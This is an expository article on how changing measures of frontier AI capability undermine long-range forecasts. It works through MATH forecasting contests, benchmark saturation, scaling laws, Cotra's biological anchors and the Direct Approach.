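# Target drift in long-range AI forecasts when the meaning of "most capable" changes

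## What a forecast of the most capable AI commits to

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at a given date. Identifying these models requires a measure, which is a procedure that turns a model's behaviour into a number or a rank. The accepted measure has changed several times. Researchers first judged language models by how well they predicted text, then by exam scores, chat users' votes, the length of the tasks they could complete and, in 2026, performance in real work. A forecast that reaches several years ahead can outlast the measure its author had in mind. Target drift is a change in what counts as the thing a forecast predicts, or a safety threshold limits, after it is written.

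MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, according to *MATH Level 5* by the research organisation Epoch AI. In August 2021 the best model scored 6.9%. The research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, then ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected 12.7% in 2022 and a little over 50% in 2025. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual score for 2022 was 50.3%, about what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

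After that, MATH stopped being useful for comparing the best models. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus a similar question, which resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. OpenAI had already said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) that MATH was no longer effective at telling frontier models apart. So on the last of the contest's four dates, in June 2025, anyone could still look up a MATH score, but it no longer showed which model was best. Another Metaculus question about MATH, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), was due to resolve in August 2025, but the site still listed it as waiting in October.

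The contest's forecasters misjudged the speed of progress, and the test also stopped being a useful sign of who was ahead. Better forecasting would have fixed only the first problem. Someone who predicted in 2021 a score of 95% on MATH would have been right, but that forecast would not have shown which of the 2025 models was strongest.

### The parts of a dated forecast

A dated forecast has five parts. The target is what the forecaster cares about, such as mathematical ability. The measure, such as accuracy on MATH, stands in for the target. The trend is the path the forecaster assumes from past scores to future ones. The threshold is the value that counts as success, and the date is the day someone checks. Steinhardt's contest asked for a number, so it had no threshold. A yes-or-no version ("Will any model pass 50% by June 2025?") would have had one.

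Forecasting sites write down some of what a forecast commits to in resolution criteria, the rules that decide how a question is settled. Good criteria fix the measure, the threshold and the date. They should also fix the version of the test and how it is run. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) argues that a score describes a model only under one protocol at one time. The target itself is usually named only in the question's title or left for the reader to assume.

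*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats artificial general intelligence as a family of related targets with no single threshold. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two targets sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart, so anyone who quotes "the experts' date" without its target can shift the forecast by decades.

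If a forecast's criteria specify a test, the literal question can still be answered after the target drifts, but the answer may no longer be relevant to the target. If the criteria refer only to "the most capable AI", someone has to choose a measure on the resolution date, and the outcome can depend on that choice.

### Four kinds of drift

Revising a test is the least visible kind of change, because the test keeps its name. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, is a weighted average of scores on about ten tests. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on version 4.1.1 of the index as 61.2, behind three of Anthropic's Claude models, the best of which, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65.7. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) issued version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which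 the best models were already scoring near the maximum, and added two tests of professional work. Astra ranked second on this version. Version 4.3 introduced harder command-line tasks and a new test of business workflows, and by 9 September the two models were tied at 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

One model ranked fourth, second and joint first on three successive versions of the same index. A forecast of a threshold score would have fared worse than a forecast of rank. Five of the six models in OpenAI's table scored above 60 on version 4.1.1, while the highest score on version 4.3 was 53. The forecast "A model will score 60 on the Intelligence Index" was already true under the old version and became false under the new one, although no model had become weaker.

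Replacement happens when people leave a test unchanged and move to another. When MATH became saturated, OpenAI switched to AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school students. Two years later, the mathematics test in its Astra announcement was the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems. Astra scored 97.6% on it, so that test is nearly saturated too. A forecaster who fitted a trend to MATH scores cannot simply extend it to AIME, because a 94.8% on MATH corresponds to no particular AIME score until someone has run the same models on both.

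A test, a category within it or the body that publishes the results can also disappear. Papers With Code, a website that recorded the best published results on many tests, closed in July 2025. It had hosted 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) notes that the data remain available, but the leaderboards are gone and the address leads to a different site. (Codesota hopes to replace Papers With Code, so it benefits if the loss looks large.) Any forecasting question that relied on one of those leaderboards lost the source that would have settled it, even if the test itself still exists.

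The remaining kind of drift can happen without a change to any test. Terms such as "most advanced", "leading" and "state of the art" are relative, so they refer to a different model whenever a better one appears. Sarma and colleagues count four companies that released new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, each briefly claiming top positions on benchmarks before the next overtook it. "The most capable model" could therefore have referred to as many as four different models in 25 days. A forecast that a freely downloadable model will match the most capable one by 2028 sets a bar that rises whenever a more capable model is released, unlike a fixed score of 90%.

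A Metaculus question on transformers, the design behind most current language models, contains two relative terms, "state-of-the-art" and "most". Users give a 98% chance that transformers will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. They are probably right, but "most benchmarks" means most of whichever benchmarks people count at that time. A question can instead tie the relative term to one ranking. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses the ranking for a single exam, Humanity's Last Exam, as one named organisation displays it at about 5 p.m. that day. This removes nearly all doubt about how to determine the answer, but the answer then covers only that exam.

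### Ordinary error

In an ordinary forecast error, the target and the measure stay the same and the forecaster misjudges the speed of progress. Several resolved questions isolate this kind of error. Two come from Metaculus, which asked in December 2020 about SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding exercises, and in January 2021 about perplexity on the One Billion Word test. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average prediction error per token (a word or a piece of one). Two more come from a survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, which included Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

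| Test and date | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, June 2021 | 90.5 | 90.4 | Metaculus |
| One Billion Word, January 2022 (perplexity, lower is better) | 21.4 | 20.25 | Metaculus |
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Steinhardt |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench, 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |

The length of the forecast does not explain the spread. Forecasts on the One Billion Word question closed about ten months before its date and missed by a little, while those in the MATH contest closed about nine months before and missed enormously. The contest website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, but that does not fully explain the MATH miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026, and the 50.3% reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th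 percentile of that forecast. There was also some bad luck, because the record-setting result came out on the day the contest forecasts fell due. They would have looked much better with a deadline one day earlier.

Forecasters can make this kind of error in either direction. In the same contest, progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering, was somewhat slower than they predicted. A track record can reveal such errors, but it takes time to build. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 Metaculus questions about AI, some running for more than six years, and found that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

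Ordinary forecast error can cause target drift, though the two are separate faults. When AI improves faster than forecast, models reach the top of the test's scale earlier than anyone planned, and people replace the test sooner. Forecasts that badly underestimate progress are therefore the most likely to reach their target date after people have stopped using the test.

### Saturation and the shape of scores

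A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists the final standings on a 500-problem version of MATH that the testing company has since archived. The top three models scored 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, so each differs from the next by a single problem. With 500 problems and a success rate of about 96%, the standard error of one score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is roughly 0.9 of a percentage point. That is more than four times the gap between neighbouring scores, so the order of the three models is close to noise.

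Leading tests often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and some do so in one jump. OpenAI reports scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra (the latter with two settings changed in the software around the model). A saturated test still separates weak models from strong ones, and it may still provide some information about the strong ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts of correctly solved problems help predict how models do on harder tasks, even where scores no longer do, although the methods fail under some changes of task.

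Saturation makes rankings unreliable, but even without saturation, claims about speed need more than a ranking. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. Saying that progress was faster this year than last requires an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Percentages may not be an interval scale for this purpose, though they look like one. For example, invented scores of 50%, 75% and 92% in three successive years show gains of 25 points and then 17, so progress seems to slow. Expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, the same scores are 0, 1.10 and 2.44. The gains are then 1.10 and 1.34, so progress seems to speed up. The scores alone do not determine which description is correct.

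Log-odds come from the logistic curve, an S-shaped line that several measures of AI capability use:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $\theta$ the ability of the model, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With $a = 1$, one more unit of ability raises its score from 50% to 73%, but a model already three units above the difficulty gains only from 95% to 98%. This flattening at the top of the curve is saturation. The curve is also flat at the bottom, where a test is so hard that real improvement barely raises the score. MATH may have been such a test in 2021.

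Analysts put different quantities on the curve's horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses the amount of training computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a common capability score, because single tests can miss even large differences between models. For ratings from user votes, the quantity is the gap between two models' ratings, and for time horizons it is the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. In each case, the resulting scale has equal units only if the curve really has the assumed shape, and a good fit to past scores does not guarantee that the shape holds beyond their range.

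### One forecast under four measures

The following numbers are invented. In 2024 someone forecasts that on 31 December 2027 the most capable AI will come from company A rather than company B. When the day arrives, each company's best model has these results:

| Measure | Company A | Company B | Forecast resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a difficult exam | 93% | 89% | Yes |
| Arena score, from users' votes between two anonymous answers | 1,450 | 1,480 | No |
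| Length of task completed half the time | 6 hours | 11 hours | No |
| Share of paid assignments that clients accept | 34% | 27% | Yes |

If one company leads on exam scores in 2027 and another leads on task length, which one has the "most capable" AI depends on the measure. A forecaster who had exams in mind in 2024 may have judged both companies perfectly and can still be marked wrong because the judges in 2027 prefer task length. Averaging the two measures does not help much, because percentages and hours have no common unit and the result depends on how they are weighted.

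Real models differ in the same way, though less neatly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that combines many tests. On the software engineering version of that index, Astra trailed by 164 to 167. Results can differ even between tests of the same kind of work. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 90 rating points higher than its predecessor on one test of office work and about 45 lower on another.

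### The succession of measures

| Measure | Main period in forecasting | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Early language models to 2023 | Perplexity on a fixed body of text |
| Exam-style tests | 2018 to 2024 | Percentage of correct answers |
| Votes by chat users | 2023 to 2026 | Arena score |
| Task length | 2025 to 2026 | Time horizon: the human completion time of tasks a model completes with a stated probability |
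| Real work | 2026 | Ratings or success rates on professional assignments |

The periods overlap, and the dates mark when forecasters gave each measure the most weight. Metaculus opened its SuperGLUE question in December 2020 and its perplexity question a month later. Exams are also still in use. In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, Humanity's Last Exam counts for 10% of the total, the same as GDPval-AA, a test built from the paid work of 44 occupations.

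## Prediction error as the measure, from early language models to 2023

A language model works by next-token prediction. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers test it on text that people have already written and look at the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has an error of $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69, on that token. If it gave the right token only 0.01, the error is 4.6. The average error over a passage of $T$ tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

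$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and loss is measured in nats. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Developers train language models to lower this loss, so they were ranking their models by a number they were already minimising.

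Two perplexities are comparable only if they come from the same text and the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 260 nats on one passage. Both gave the passage the same probability, $e^{-260}$, so they predict it equally well. But if one tokeniser cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 100, the first model averages 2.0 nats per token and the second 2.6, which gives perplexities of 7.4 and 13.5. Dividing the loss by the length of the text in bytes, instead of the number of tokens, removes this difference. A loss of 260 nats is 375 bits, so if the passage is 500 bytes long, both models score 0.75 bits per byte.

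Perplexity scores on different texts are not directly comparable, because some texts are easier to predict than others. In 1992 the lowest published perplexity on the Brown Corpus, a million words of varied American English, was about 247 per word. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported a score of 7.16 for DeepMind's model Chinchilla on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Much of that drop must be real progress, but the two scores alone cannot show how much.

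### Scaling laws

Loss became useful for forecasting once researchers found that it falls predictably. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the models' shape, which barely mattered. The number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the amount of computation $C$ mattered a great deal. Each followed a power law as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

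$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ depend on the tokeniser. The exponents give the rate of improvement. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and each tenfold increase in computation lowers it by about 11%.

The laws also implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this guidance. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

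Hoffmann and colleagues found that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best allocation in three ways. One method fixed the model size and varied the amount of text, and another fixed the computation and varied the model size. The last fitted a formula to all the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

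$E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what people write. The other terms are the added loss from a finite model and finite training. All three methods suggested increasing parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the computation means about 3.2 times as much of each. The paper attributes the earlier result partly to Kaplan and colleagues not adjusting the training schedule to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than they should have.

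The new law predicted that the best model for the computation used to train Gopher should have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, though DeepMind warned that some test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The fitted formula gives a loss of 1.936 for Chinchilla and 1.993 for Gopher, so a gap of 0.057 nats per token went with a gain of 7.6 points on the exam.

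Kaplan and colleagues had also conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance at around $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten. At that point their laws contradicted each other, because the loss expected from that much computation was lower than the slowly growing supply of text would allow. Training Gopher had already taken $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations. But the contradiction came from training on too little text and mostly disappears when text is scaled in step with parameters, so the conjecture was an ordinary forecast error.

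OpenAI used the method to predict GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of the company's own code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a curve, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, which the company fitted to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The company made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and it was accurate. OpenAI also predicted the success rate on some short programming problems, but other abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

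### Biological anchors

Scaling laws forecast loss, but most people who want to know about future AI do not care about loss. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, addressed this by replacing the capability target with a quantity of computation. She wanted to know when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Her model addresses the narrower question of what year a developer might be able to afford the computation to train such a system.

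The first half of the model estimates how much computation that is, in floating-point operations (FLOP), using the methods of 2020. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six guesses about what it would take to match it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the medians and the weights:

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
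| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with quick feedback | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network with slower feedback | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network with very slow feedback | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
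| Evolution | All neural activity since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. For the neural-network anchors, Cotra estimated the brain's processing rate, inferred how many parameters a network running at that rate would have, and used scaling laws to find how much training data it would need. She then multiplied by the horizon, roughly how much experience the system needs to tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon could be anything from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), and Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty.

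The second half projects what developers can afford. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Combining both parts of the forecast gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

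Using computation as the measure protected the forecast from changes in tests, because a FLOP is the same unit in 2050 as in 2020. But the anchors are in FLOP at 2020 efficiency, so the model depends on an estimate of effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and most of the error came from that estimate.

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. She had been close on spending and prices, but she had assumed that algorithms would improve about 30% a year, and the observed rate was about 200%. Effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The middle of the anchors is roughly twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, a gap that would take 22 years to close at a constant 3.6-fold rate and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Starting from GPT-3's $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, the faster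 rate reaches about $10^{29}$ in 2026, which is past the lifetime anchor but still a thousandth of the short-horizon one.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out this weakness early, but only as an aside while complaining that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law.

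Another objection is to Cotra's judgment that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. That judgment rested partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, notes that these comparisons would have produced much the same estimate 20 years earlier or later. If so, that part of the forecast did not measure the state of AI in 2020.

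In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Some of the reasons were ordinary corrections, such as her having underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. But the first reason on her list, which is roughly in order of importance, was a lower bar for what AI had to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because AI progress would then speed up and the other capabilities would follow.

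Part of the ten-year shift was therefore target drift, because Cotra herself had changed what she was forecasting. She has since joined METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and now bases her forecasts partly on the length of the tasks those systems complete. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated, with no humans necessary, by the end of 2026. Comparing this figure with the dates from 2020 and 2022 means comparing forecasts of three different things.

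### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from a model's loss instead of the brain. Its method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, converts that loss into the length of text the model can write before an expert can tell that a human did not write it.

Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether its author is a human or a model. When the author is human, each token gives the judge on average $L - E$ nats of evidence, the gap between the model's loss and that of a perfect predictor. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 nats. The length of text required is therefore about

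$$k \approx \frac{2.2}{L - E}$$

For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a gap of 0.246 nats, so an ideal judge would need about nine tokens. Real judges are much less efficient, so the method multiplies $k$ by a correction factor. The forecaster then chooses an economically important length, such as that of a scientific paper, and works backwards to the loss and computation required. As with the biological anchors, the forecaster then uses projections of spending, prices and algorithms to convert the computation into a date.

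*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) identifies two key assumptions. One is that indistinguishable work is sufficient evidence of ability, so a model can program if experts cannot tell its code from an expert programmer's. The other is that scaling laws will continue to hold. The first is fairly safe because it does not require every capable model to produce indistinguishable work. A model might automate a job without imitating the people who do it, so Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound on the computation required.

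The estimate depends far more on the second assumption, about how slow human judges are. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a model needs about three million times as much computation to pass as human for ten times as long. A tenfold error in that assumption therefore makes the computation estimate wrong by a factor of about three million, which can move the forecast date by many years.

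Epoch AI was cautious about dates. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets readers choose their own inputs, and Epoch AI took the results to mean that current trends would probably lead to AI with dramatic effects on science and growth "within several decades". It added that these were not its authors' overall views. Counted from 2023, "several decades" is too vague to judge right or wrong in 2026. Barnett calls the method very speculative in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which introduces it. In the discussion below *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a reply defending the approach gives a personal estimate of about $10^{32}$ FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

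Barnett and Besiroglu later helped check the formula behind their forecast. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that the published coefficients fitted the underlying data poorly and disagreed with the results of the original paper's other two methods. Correcting the coefficients brings the forecast dates closer. An ideal judge then needs about 14 tokens instead of nine to recognise Chinchilla, and passing for ten times as long takes about 400,000 times the computation instead of three million times.

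The finding that models need more text affects the two kinds of forecast in opposite ways. Cotra based the model's size on the brain, then estimated how much data it would need. She had assumed, largely from Kaplan and colleagues, that data should grow as $N^{0.8}$. Hoffmann and colleagues' result implied that it should grow in proportion to $N$, so the same model needed more computation to train and the forecast date moved later. If a forecast instead fixes a target loss, as the Direct Approach does, more efficient training makes the date earlier. A reader made this point under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, where others were puzzled that more efficient training could be a reason to expect a delay.

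### Why loss stopped defining the frontier

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and it does not show which tasks a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. Chinchilla is an example of how uneven the link can be. It had a lower loss than Gopher and did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Someone who knew only the two losses could have guessed that Chinchilla would do better overall, but not where it would do worse. (Whether equal falls in loss mean equal gains in capability is a further problem.)

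Training on human feedback then separated loss from usefulness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the second scored highly.

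Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By prediction error, GPT-3 should have ranked higher. For models of these sizes trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives losses of roughly 2.27 nats for the smaller and 2.00 for the larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A model achieves low loss by continuing a text as people on the internet would, and a question on the internet is often followed by more questions or a bad answer.

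The comparison measured preference, so it does not show that the small model knew more than the large one. OpenAI's later results for GPT-4 suggest that training on human feedback changes a model's knowledge very little. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams before this training and 74.0% after it. Exams could therefore still rank models after human feedback had changed how they wrote. Perplexity on ordinary text was a poor guide to a chatbot, because its developers had deliberately trained it to write differently from such text.

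Outsiders also lost access to a loss figure they could compare across models. OpenAI reported GPT-4's loss only on private code and did not disclose the model's size or training computation. Other companies could not test their own models on that code, so outsiders could not use the most successful public prediction of a loss to tell whether GPT-4 was ahead of its rivals.

### Loss in 2025 and 2026

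Developers still train language models by minimising cross-entropy and use it to plan training runs. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that a developer can usually afford to train a large model only once, so it has to choose the settings in advance. The usual starting point is Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal.

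According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text, and *Chinchilla Scaling* cites work in which better data lowered it. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that there is no settled explanation of why loss follows a power law. The case for extending the curve therefore still rests mainly on how well it has fitted so far.

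Long-range forecasters still use computation in their forecasts but have changed what they compare it with. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will become so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. Like Cotra's model, the group's original model estimates the effective compute required, but it bases the estimate on the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete rather than on the brain.

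## Exam-style benchmarks and forecasts of their scores, 2018 to 2024

An exam-style benchmark is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. Its makers write the questions or take them from existing exams, and they usually set some aside for testing so that developers can train on the rest. A tester gives the model each question in a standard format, often after a few solved examples, and a program compares its answers with the key. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Anyone who can send questions to a model can test it this way, even if its developer keeps the training data secret. People can also take the same exam for comparison.

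The format affects what a score means. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on a test with four options per question. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance $g$ of guessing correctly, its expected score is

$$s = k + (1-k)g, \quad \text{so} \quad k = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, which is what a test-taker would average by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing among the four options on the rest. MATH requires a written answer, so guessing helps much less.

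### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

| Test | Released | Content | Early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | Nine tasks on short English texts, such as judging whether one sentence implies another | About 70 |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | Eight harder language tasks | About 70 |
| MMLU | 2020 | Four-option questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | 44% (GPT-3) |
| GPQA | 2023 | Graduate-level science questions that a web search does not easily answer | 39% (GPT-4) |
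| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | Harder questions with up to ten options | 73% (GPT-4o) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | About 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields | Under 10% |

Models passed the human baseline on GLUE about a year after its release, and on SuperGLUE after about 20 months, in January 2021. MMLU separated the best models for longer, but GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023, when the usual estimate for human experts was about 90%. MMLU-Pro added answer options and removed easy questions, so comparing its scores with MMLU's requires linking the two through models tested on both.

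GPQA's hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, lasted less than three years before Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index. Humanity's Last Exam is still in use, but scores have risen quickly. In October 2025, nine months after the exam's release, Metaculus users' median forecast for the best score before 2026 was 51.9%. Test makers may struggle to keep up because, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* points out, writing and checking new questions takes time and money.

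### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which the large developers regularly cite when they release models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. Their index compares the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

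$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

The index is 1 if the top five models tie. It was at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that very large tests do not dominate the results. If a test has 10,000 questions and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.8. With the real number of questions, it would be almost zero. In the paper's own check, using the real number barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but left only 18% of them in the same one of its five saturation categories. The index also leaves out the second half of the definition, so five models bunched at 30% would count as saturated. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure,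 and the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions reduce the standard error used in the index. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

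Some popular remedies for saturation made no detectable difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Keeping questions private didn't seem to help either, although only four of the 60 tests did this. Multilingual tests seemed to last longer, but they were also 16 months younger on average. The figure for young tests matters most to forecasters. If over 40% of them are already saturated, a forecasting question about a new test can easily stay open longer than the test remains useful.

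### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's 2021 contest ran on the forecasting site Hypermind and covered four tests: MATH, MMLU, adversarial CIFAR-10 and Something Something v2, which tests whether models recognise actions in videos. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool covering forecasts for four dates, so the average payout was about $20 per forecast. Forecasters entered probability distributions, so their uncertainty could be checked as well as their central estimates.

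| Date | 2021 forecast for MATH | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | About 90% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

The 2024 score comes from *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024), a short Marginal Revolution blog post. The 2025 figure is the score Metaculus used to resolve its own question in January. The contest's forecasters gave a range of roughly 40% to 60% for 2025. The site's limits may have made this range narrower than they wanted.

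MMLU also improved faster than expected, reaching 67.5% in June 2022 against a forecast of 57.1%. Both language-model results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, while the results on the other two tests fell within them. On video recognition, the forecast of 73.0% was close to the actual 75.3%.

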